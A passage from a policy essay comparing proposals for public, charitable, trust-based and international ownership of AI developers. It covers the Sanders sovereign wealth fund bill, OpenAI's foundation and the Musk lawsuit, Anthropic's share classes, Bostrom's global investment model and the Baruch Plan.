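Others want the government to own AI companies outright. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control AI. Nationalization would end the deadlock on the board, since a sole owner can order managers not to release a model. It would also give that power to whoever runs the government. The president cannot nationalize companies without Congress. Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. Congress could authorize a takeover but would have to pay the owners. At the June valuations, the companies covered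 by the Sanders bill would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year.

The table assumes that every plan covers those same companies and pays out 5 percent a year. OpenAI's plan would probably cover fewer, so its figure is an upper limit.

| Plan | Public's share | How the public gets it | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50 percent | Compulsory tax in shares | $1,020 |
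| OpenAI's plan, as reported | 5 percent | Donation | $100 |
| Trump's stakes | Not announced | Negotiation with each company | Unknown |
| Nationalization | 100 percent | Forced purchase | $2,040, before the cost of buying the companies |

The Democrats' victory in the November elections has so far done little for any of these plans. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers intend to introduce bills on electricity costs, independent testing and liability, but mentions neither public shares nor nationalization. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sanders will bring back a different bill in January, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The fund bill will lapse with the old Congress unless someone reintroduces it. It had no cosponsors when Sanders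 announced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no step after the bill's referral to committee on June 18. If Trump vetoed a new version, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A small voluntary stake seems more likely for now, because it needs only the agreement of companies that have already offered one and perhaps a short law allowing the government to hold the shares.

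### What the June survey measured

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) made a poll about the Sanders bill widely known in July. The polling company Verasight had surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, just as Sanders introduced the bill. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 849 of them read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Of this group, 69 percent supported the proposal, but only 21 percent supported it strongly. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent of them supported the proposal.

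The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and about twice that for a comparison between two halves of it, so the five-point difference could be chance. Naming Sanders did seem to lower support among Republicans, which fell from 59 to 48 percent in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

Respondents to the question about the fund could not answer that they were unsure. Verasight offered that option in a question about whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, and 56 percent chose it. The question about the fund also left out the commission, the forced splits and the effect on existing shareholders, some of whom are saving for retirement. The result is good evidence that the idea appeals to people across party lines, but weak evidence that they would support this bill after a campaign against it. More respondents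 in the same survey supported a public veto than public ownership, with 81 percent in favor of letting the government block the release of a risky AI system.

### Would anyone still invest?

The American Action Forum predicts that government stakes would slow innovation. Sanders's supporters can answer that a one-time tax on existing shares does not undo investments already made. This is a good answer for the first payment if investors believe Congress won't repeat the tax, but it doesn't work for the rule on new shares.

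Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the Fund, needs $10 billion for a data center. New investors will pay only if they receive stock worth $10 billion, and the company must then give the Fund an equal amount of stock for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, but the new shares make up $20 billion of that, so the old shares have fallen from $100 billion to $90 billion. The Fund and the private owners each lose $5 billion on their old shares, but the Fund also receives $10 billion in new ones. Raising the money this way costs the private owners $5 billion, so they would much rather borrow or build less.

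Congress could exempt shares that a company sells for cash. But after this one sale, the Fund would own only about 45 percent and could no longer block resolutions.

The $200 million threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If a company worth $4 billion has receipts of $199 million and earns another $2 million, its owners would lose half their stock, worth $2 billion. To avoid this, they might split the company or turn customers away. The bill prevents splitting by counting companies under the same control together, but only a tax that rises gradually with size would remove the incentive to turn customers away.

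Companies could also leave the United States. The bill would treat a company that moves its headquarters abroad as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if it still had its management and a large part of its business in the United States. But it could not stop founders from starting new companies abroad, in London for example.

### One shareholder in every rival

An ordinary OpenAI shareholder doesn't care if a price cut by the company hurts Anthropic. Suppose the cut would raise OpenAI's profit by $10 million and lower Anthropic's by $16 million. OpenAI's private shareholders would gain, but a Fund that owned half of each company would gain $5 million from its OpenAI stake and lose $8 million from its Anthropic stake. It would have a financial reason to oppose the cut, even though customers would benefit.

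The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all of the representatives have the same goals. Deliberate price-fixing is unlikely, because the commission has a duty to promote fair competition and would represent the people who pay the prices. A more serious problem is that the prohibition might also prevent the commission from slowing AI down.

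Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission persuaded OpenAI to delay a dangerous model for three months, Anthropic could take its customers, so the commission would want Anthropic to delay too. But a joint delay looks very much like coordinating how the two companies compete. As drafted, the bill might let the commission slow down only one company at a time, when slowing them all down together would be safer and fairer. An exception for safety would allow joint delays.

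### A public paid not to object

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with so much AI stock would make sure the companies never failed. The bill bars the Fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money. Smaller stakes create the same incentive. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion to the government, which would profit from helping the company grow.

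Voters would have the same conflict of interest. RadicalxChange reports a worry that people might stop objecting to how companies use AI if they were paid as its owners. A safety law that reduced the companies' value by 10 percent would cost the Fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year. Some voters would gladly pay that for safety, but the companies would remind them of the cost at every election.

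The organization answers that owners also have a reason to improve what they own. This is true of risks that lower profits, such as a scandal that drives customers away, but less convincing when a dangerous product is profitable. The government could reduce the conflict by investing the Fund's money in the whole economy, as Norway's oil fund invests around the world, but it would have to sell most of its AI shares and give up their votes. If the main aim is to control what developers do, a regulator that receives none of their profits is better placed to do so.

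The American Action Forum also fears political favoritism. Companies might use their government directors to keep out new competitors, and suppliers might win business through connections to the White House. The commission's fixed terms and party limits offer some protection against one president, but less when the president's party also controls Congress, because the leaders of the majority then write all the lists.

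### Tax or taking?

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The government doesn't have to compensate people for ordinary taxes, so supporters would argue that the law imposes a tax. Opponents would reply that ordinary taxes are payable in money and don't give the government board seats. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on companies concentrated in a few states. This is probably why the bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity rather than a tax on owning shares.

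Letting companies pay in cash instead of shares would make the requirement look more like a tax, but the public would get no votes. Buying shares at the market price would avoid the legal problem. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in its own AI start-ups. That amount can buy a significant share of a small company, but less than a thousandth of one worth $1 trillion.

### How Nozick and Cohen would judge the tax

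On Nozick's theory, shareholders who obtained their stock through a series of just steps are entitled to all of it. He compared taxes on earnings from labor to forced labor, and the rule on employees' shares comes close to such a tax, because the company would have to give the Fund a share whenever an engineer earned one.

Nozick could accept the transfer only as rectification for an earlier injustice. The bill's findings allege one, accusing "oligarchs" of essentially stealing people's creative work. But rectification should go to the people who suffered the injustice. A Fund that paid everyone equally would give someone who never wrote anything as much as Andrea Bartz, whose novels Anthropic copied. Nozick did suggest that a rough redistribution might be acceptable when nobody can trace who wronged whom. That could cover hundreds of millions of forgotten forum posts, but it would not explain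 why Nvidia, which makes chips, should give up half its stock.

Cohen's story of Able and Infirm seems a better fit for the bill's 50 percent share. If developers and the public jointly owned the knowledge in the training data, and neither could use it without the other's consent, they would split the gains equally. But developers can replace some of the data with synthetic text or out-of-copyright books, which improves their bargaining position and reduces the public's share below half. The bill contains no argument for 50 percent rather than Paine's 10. Cohen also assumed joint ownership rather than arguing for it. And since he came to reject self-ownership, he would not have accepted the developers' talent as a reason to let them keep the other half.

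Both philosophers would have trouble justifying a dividend limited to Americans. If the inheritance belongs to humanity, as the bill states, Americans have no special claim to it. Divided among 8.3 billion people, the $350 billion comes to about $42 each. RadicalxChange also points out that a national dividend doesn't match something that people all over the world built. Congress can reply that it taxes the companies it can reach and that other countries may do the same, but most countries have no frontier developer to tax. A consistent bill would send part of the money abroad, which would make it even less likely to pass.

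### A price the owner has to accept

Another scheme would charge developers for their models without taking any shares. RadicalxChange calls it partial common ownership, though it does not open the model to everyone as common ownership would. A lab names a price for its model and pays a percentage of that price as a yearly fee. It must sell the model to anyone who offers the price. The lab can reduce its fee by naming a lower price, but it then risks having to sell the model for that amount.

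Whether the lab names an honest price depends on the fee. Let V be what the model is worth to the lab, P the price it names, f the fee rate, and q the chance that someone buys at that price within the year. On average the lab ends the year with

V + q × (P − V) − f × P.

The middle term is its expected gain from a sale, and the last is the fee. Now suppose the lab has named its true value, so that P = V, and considers adding a dollar. It would receive the extra dollar only if the model sold, so the dollar is worth q on average. It would cost f in fees. The higher price also makes a sale slightly less likely, but this doesn't matter to a lab that would receive exactly what the model is worth to it. The lab therefore has no reason to move away from its true value when

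f = q,

where q is the chance that someone would buy at that value.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its lab, and the lab has a 20 percent chance of finding a buyer at that price. Adding $100 million to the price brings in another $20 million on average. A fee of 20 percent of the price also rises by $20 million, so the lab gains nothing by exaggerating. If the fee is 5 percent, it rises by only $5 million, and the lab names too high a price. If the fee is 30 percent, the lab names too low a price, because it saves more in fees than it expects to lose on a sale.

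In this example, a fee that gets the lab to name an honest price is $2 billion a year, and it discourages improvements. If the lab makes its model worth $100 million more and prices it honestly, it owes another $20 million a year. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who popularized the idea in their book *Radical Markets* (2018), therefore recommended a lower fee and accepted somewhat exaggerated prices. To set the fee, the government would also have to guess the chance of a sale, which differs from model to model. And because rivals catch up within months, a lab would have to name a new price several times a year.

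Taiwan used a system of this kind for land from 1954 to 1977. Owners declared the value of their land, and only the state could force them to sell at that value. RadicalxChange concludes that a single possible buyer can keep owners honest if it has enough money and must follow clear rules. The money matters because, under the formula, landowners who pay a 2 percent fee but see only a 1 percent chance that the state will buy do best to declare too little. The precedent suggests that a government can run such a system for two decades, but it does not establish that the declared values were accurate. A government that wanted AI labs to declare honest values would need to have many billions of dollars ready.

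### The highest bidder and the leftover copy

The highest bidder for a frontier model may be the least careful one, whereas the highest bidder for land is often the one who will use it best. Suppose a cautious company could earn $8 billion from a model, while a reckless one could earn $12 billion by selling it to anyone, including criminals who would do $6 billion of damage. The reckless company would win the bidding, but the public would be $2 billion better off if the cautious one ran the model.

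RadicalxChange recognizes this problem and suggests that a public trust keep the model and license it only to operators that have passed a safety review. A better operator could take over the license at the price the current one had named. This would exclude the reckless company, but safety would then depend entirely on the review. There would also be fewer possible buyers, which would make a sale less likely, so a fee that used to produce honest prices would now be too high.

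The second difficulty is that a lab can sell its model and keep a copy. The buyer can't check every drive where the lab might have stored the weights. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to a single owner, but only $3 billion to each of two competing owners. A buyer who expects the lab to keep a copy will offer no more than $3 billion. The lab can then set a price slightly above $3 billion, pay a fee on less than a third of the model's true value, and be fairly sure that nobody will buy.

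Inspectors could order the lab to delete its weights, and the companies that rent it chips could report whether it was still running the model. But its engineers would keep what they learned and could train a similar model for much less money the second time. A public trust could reduce the problem by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting licensed operators use the model without receiving them, though it would then need a great many chips. Chips and data centers would be easier to trade at self-declared prices than models, because a company that sells a data center cannot keep a copy of it.

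## OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust: control on behalf of humanity

The Sanders bill would force AI companies to share ownership with the public. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, already claim to work on humanity's behalf. OpenAI began as a charity, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but the public has no vote in either company.

An organization can serve people who have no vote in its decisions. When parents leave money in trust for a child, the trustee holds the title and makes the decisions for the child's benefit. The child has no say, but a court will intervene if the trustee spends the money on himself. A developer could hold a model for everyone in the same way, as long as somebody could enforce that purpose.

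### A charity that builds AI

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its charter committed it to developing AI that would benefit the public and ruled out private gain. In terms of the bundle of rights, a charity's directors can manage, license or sell what it owns, but they can't take the profits, and it has no shareholders to receive them.

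A charity's assets must serve its purpose even if its directors lose interest in that purpose. A charity that sells its business to investors must get a fair price and use the money for charity. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business in the 1990s, about $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

However, OpenAI's purpose is too broad to constrain its decisions much. The charter mentioned publishing technology for the public benefit "when applicable". OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and kept those of GPT-3 secret a year later, and it could defend both decisions as good for humanity.

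Donations did not cover the cost of chips, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity.

In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't stop the employees from taking their know-how to a company with plenty of compute. Cohen warned about this kind of veto, which gives its holders a legal right but little practical power.

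### What the charity got in 2025

OpenAI abandoned the caps in October 2025. The capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

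Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money AI makes. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, and the charity would have received nothing until investors reached them. If the company eventually pays out X billion dollars, the charity gets X − 1,000 under the caps and 0.26X with its shares. The two are equal when

X − 1,000 = 0.26X, so X ≈ 1,350.

If the company pays out $500 billion, the foundation gets $130 billion, whereas under the caps it would have received nothing. If the company pays out $5 trillion, the foundation gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The caps were therefore worth most to the public if AI concentrated enormous wealth in one company, which is the outcome they were meant to guard against. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the stock rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. OpenAI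 could add that investors disliked the caps and might not have funded the growth needed for the caps to matter.

OpenAI had originally planned to end the charity's control as well. It dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials could have gone to court over the restructuring. They agreed not to object on several conditions:

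- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also sit on the company's board.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes to the way OpenAI is governed.

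The safety committee can veto a release before the weights are published, which is when a veto matters most because nobody can recall them afterwards. The condition about separate directors reveals a weakness in the foundation's control. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the power to dismiss the company's directors was held mostly by those same directors. Two directors from outside the company's board can object to a decision but can't outvote the rest.

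### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused the two men of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026), or $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

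On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. The finding ended his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Local News Matters explains that his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, because it depended on the breach claim.

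Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk had three years to sue and did so in federal court in August 2024, so his suit was too late if he knew of the alleged breach before August 2021. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. An appeal looks difficult because the judge said substantial evidence supported the verdict.

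OpenAI had another defense, which the verdict did not address. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's money came without conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce". A donor who gives a university money for a cancer laboratory may be able to insist that it be spent on the laboratory, but one who gives money for no stated purpose usually has no more control over it than a stranger. Musk therefore had to show that he had attached a condition to his gifts, and showing that OpenAI had let humanity down would not have been enough.

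### Who can enforce a purpose

A charity's beneficiaries are an open-ended group, so there is no obvious person to bring a lawsuit, as there is with a trust for a child. American law generally leaves it to the state attorney general to sue on their behalf. Directors can usually sue too, as can some donors and people with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable nursing home. Ordinary members of the public can't. If they could, a charity might spend its donations on fighting lawsuits from people who disagreed with it.

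This rule works tolerably well for a local hospital, because the patients can vote for the attorney general. OpenAI's beneficiary is humanity. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, but the two states have only about 40 million residents, or

40 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.5 percent

of the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit. The officials also have their own voters to please. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which is more useful to Californians than to anyone else.

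OpenAI's conversion still shows that an enforceable purpose has some value. The charity kept its power over the board because two officials had the authority to object. A company that had only promised to do good could have abandoned that promise without consulting them.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also consider shareholders' financial interests and the people the company's conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before going public.

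Being a public benefit corporation mostly gives directors more freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether he would be a good owner. But Delaware allows only shareholders to sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against other interests, so someone who loses a job to Claude and owns no stock can't. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that meant about 24,100 shares.

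Anthropic relies more on its unusual share structure, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven founders' company | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
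| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |

The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote decides the other three (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither has a say in choosing directors. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly 10 percent of the company. If they give away 80 percent of their stock, as they have pledged, they will keep about 2 percent of the profits and more than half of the general vote.

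The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic went public. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose their own successors.

If Anthropic's trustees believed that a model due for release next week was dangerous, they couldn't order the company to hold it back, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could advise the directors and, if ignored, replace four of them, but the new majority might not act in time. OpenAI's safety committee could halt such a release itself. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found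 that the charter in force before the offering did require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### How Anthropic's arrangement could end

The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1 percent splits in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, so these ordinary shareholders decide the matter. If the Class A holders split 60 to 40, for example, the founders' votes split 60 to 40 as well.

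The trust's share has no expiry date, but shareholders can override the trust. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which they described as a failsafe for investors. They also wrote that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier analysis of the company's charter, raised the concern that shareholders could use this enforcement power to subvert the trust.

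Outsiders have had difficulty checking the rules. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also reported that the trust's terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed its registration statement days later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

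On that reading, the trust is well protected against outside investors but poorly against the founders and staff. This makes sense if the main danger is that outside investors will push Anthropic to cut corners. It is less reassuring if the founders make a mistake, or if employees whose wealth is in Anthropic stock vote to protect its price.

### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model that would give people a say over artificial general intelligence (AGI) by letting them buy shares in the companies that build it. He expects AGI to transform the economy, the labor market and national security. In his model, one or more listed companies build AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States. People, pension funds and governments anywhere may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent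 for any one country. The host government can block dangerous products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes, a promise the Sanders bill would presumably break.

Bostrom argues that this would include more people than a government project. A project owned by the United States would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans share control equally and nobody else has any, the coefficient is

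1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, which is very unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further.

Bostrom also thinks his model is easier to achieve. It uses existing property and company law, needs no massive public funding and suits the people who now run AI companies. An international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center, could take years to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. Rival governments that owned shares would also have something to lose by sabotaging the company. Bostrom admits this would not persuade them to give up their own projects at present.

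Another advantage is what he calls a "dual veto". A private company and its host government can each refuse to take part in something the other wants, whereas a government that owns the laboratory can go ahead on its own. This is like Cohen's field with two joint owners, except that the company doesn't need the government's permission until the law requires it.

### Votes follow money

The Gini coefficient is a reasonable measure of how profits are distributed but a poor measure of how control is distributed, because a shareholder who loses every vote controls nothing. An alternative measure is the smallest number of people who could outvote everyone else. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth, and that stocks are even more concentrated. If AGI shares were distributed like wealth, the richest 1 percent, about 83 million people, would hold roughly half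 the votes. In his idealized American project, a majority would require about 170 million people. By this measure, the national project spreads control more widely, though all 170 million live in one country.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. But at Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, 1 percent of the company cost about $17.5 billion, more than many poor countries' governments spend in a year.

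His model also allows some shares to carry more votes than others. He gives the example of Class A shares with one vote each and Class C shares with 1,000, which might go to founders. Suppose the world buys 99 Class A shares and the founders keep one Class C share. The founders then have

1,000 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 91 percent

of the votes with 1 percent of the stock. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely distributed, but nothing in the model guarantees it. Anthropic's stock has been on sale since November 2026, and the company warned buyers that they generally can't affect any shareholder vote. Investors bought about $81 billion of it anyway, so a developer can evidently raise enormous sums without giving up control.

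Some people object to any reward for the founders and early investors, who they think made the world more dangerous by starting a race. Under the model, governments can tax the resulting fortunes heavily but not confiscate them. That will do little to satisfy critics who think the companies should never have built the technology.

### Shareholders in a hurry

Shareholders typically elect directors once a year. If AI progress becomes very fast, a company could develop and release several generations of models between two meetings. Bostrom recognizes that ordinary regulation would also be too slow. He compares rapid AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field, and expects the outcome to depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. He suggests putting government representatives inside the company or having a board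 monitor it continuously.

These are sensible proposals, but they shift power from shareholders to the host government. Foreign investors would depend on the goodwill of a government they can't vote out. The United States can already block large foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and its November rule on chip exports suggests that it is unwilling to share control of AI with China.

Bostrom's strongest protection for foreigners is a technical switch that would keep data centers running only while enough countries sent them coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, five countries could withdraw without any effect, but a sixth withdrawal would shut the machines down. That would give other governments a veto they could use without waiting for a shareholder meeting. Bostrom proposes the switch to stop the United States from seizing the company, but countries could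 also use it to stop a dangerous training run. The American government would have to accept the switch first, and could later remove it from machines on American soil.

### Who can stop a decision, and who can replace the deciders

| | Can stop a release | Can replace the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board; the foundation's safety committee | The foundation |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The trust for four seats; usually the founders for three |
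| Open global investment | The company's board; the host government | Shareholders, according to their votes |

The American government can also stop releases by OpenAI and Anthropic if Congress gives it the power, so the companies differ mainly in their internal controls. OpenAI's controls are better for stopping a release, because a committee outside the company's board can act immediately. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the people they supervise, but they must act through the directors they appoint.

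Neither company has a good way to replace the people who control it. The foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so a foolish majority can keep appointing people who agree with it. An attorney general could ask a court to intervene at OpenAI if the directors broke the law, but not if they made an honest mistake. Bostrom's shareholders could vote out bad directors if the company gave them enough votes and they noticed the problem in time.

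Both companies could improve on this without giving everyone a vote. OpenAI could let an outside body choose some of the foundation's directors. Anthropic could let a group of governments, or an assembly of people drawn by lot from many countries, fill one of the trust's five seats. That trustee could not outvote the others, but she would learn what they were deciding, and they could not choose her successor.

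## The Baruch Plan and the deep seabed: ownership by all countries

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are supposed to serve humanity, but most people have no say in who runs them. Governments have twice tried to give a resource to an owner that represents all countries. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and the plants that process it, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1982 a United Nations treaty declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". That treaty is in force, but nobody has mined commercially under it, and the US government is preparing to issue its own mining licenses.

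### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. The plan built on a report by a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what its owners intended. Under a rule that only an international authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

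The authority would therefore own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the reactors that produce plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under license. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no more than its rivals could by seizing theirs, and the rivals would have time to react.

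Baruch added a rule that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a country from punishment for breaking the nuclear rules. Seven of the Council's eleven votes would then have been enough to punish a country, and the Soviet Union could rely only on its own vote and Poland's. Acheson thought the rule would only put the Soviets off, since punishing a great power would mean war however the Council voted.

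The plan had a fixed order:

1. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, and its inspectors get access to every country.
2. It takes over the mines and dangerous plants, and the punishments come into force.
3. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and hands over the rest of its know-how.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all of them within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto or to let a foreign authority run part of its economy.

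Both sides had reason to worry about the process breaking down halfway. Baruch wanted inspections before disarmament, so a breakdown would have left the United States with both its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium mines. If the United States had disarmed first, as Gromyko proposed, it would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. Smaller steps might have helped, such as destroying one bomb for every few mines inspected. But these steps would not have been equally reversible, because the United States could have rebuilt its bombs after the Soviets had permanently revealed where their mines were.

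The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviets still needed four years to build their own, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors. The Baruch Plan sensibly concentrated on nuclear material, which a spy couldn't copy. Chips play a similar role in AI, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The compute needed for a given AI capability also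 falls quickly, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb fell slowly. An authority that owned all the largest data centers would therefore soon have to take over the medium-sized ones too.

### Minerals that belong to mankind

Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, mostly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, urged governments to agree on who owned the deep seabed before the industrial countries divided it among themselves.

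Settling ownership before a resource is in use is unusual. Beraja and Yuchtman (2026) argue in *Growth at the Resource Frontier* that new resources normally go first to whoever works out how to use them, and the law follows. Early radio stations took frequencies by broadcasting on them. An Illinois court sided with the first user in 1926, and a year later Congress created a licensing commission, which in effect gave the existing stations their rights for free. Beraja and Yuchtman think AI companies took online text in the same way, gambling that the courts would approve. Governments could settle ownership of the seabed first because no company was making money from it yet.

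The Convention on the Law of the Sea followed in 1982. Its text, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), forbids any state or company to appropriate the seabed beyond national borders. All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. This is closer to public ownership than to Cohen's joint ownership, because the Authority can decide by vote and no single country has a veto. Nobody may sell the "resources" while they are still in the ground. Once a licensed miner has brought them up, the treaty calls them "minerals", and the miner may sell them under the Authority's rules.

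The Authority was also supposed to mine, through a company of its own called the Enterprise. The treaty gave it sites and technology.

A company that wants to mine has to propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority reserves one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company gets the other. Suppose the whole area is worth $100 million. If the company divides it 70 to 30, the Authority takes the $70 million part and leaves the company with $30 million, so the company does best to divide it evenly. The Authority therefore doesn't have to pay for its own survey, though a company could still cheat by hiding some of its data.

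Under the 1982 terms, a company with a mining contract had to sell its equipment and know-how to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy them elsewhere. Developing countries with a reserved site had the same right to buy.

### What the 1994 agreement gave up

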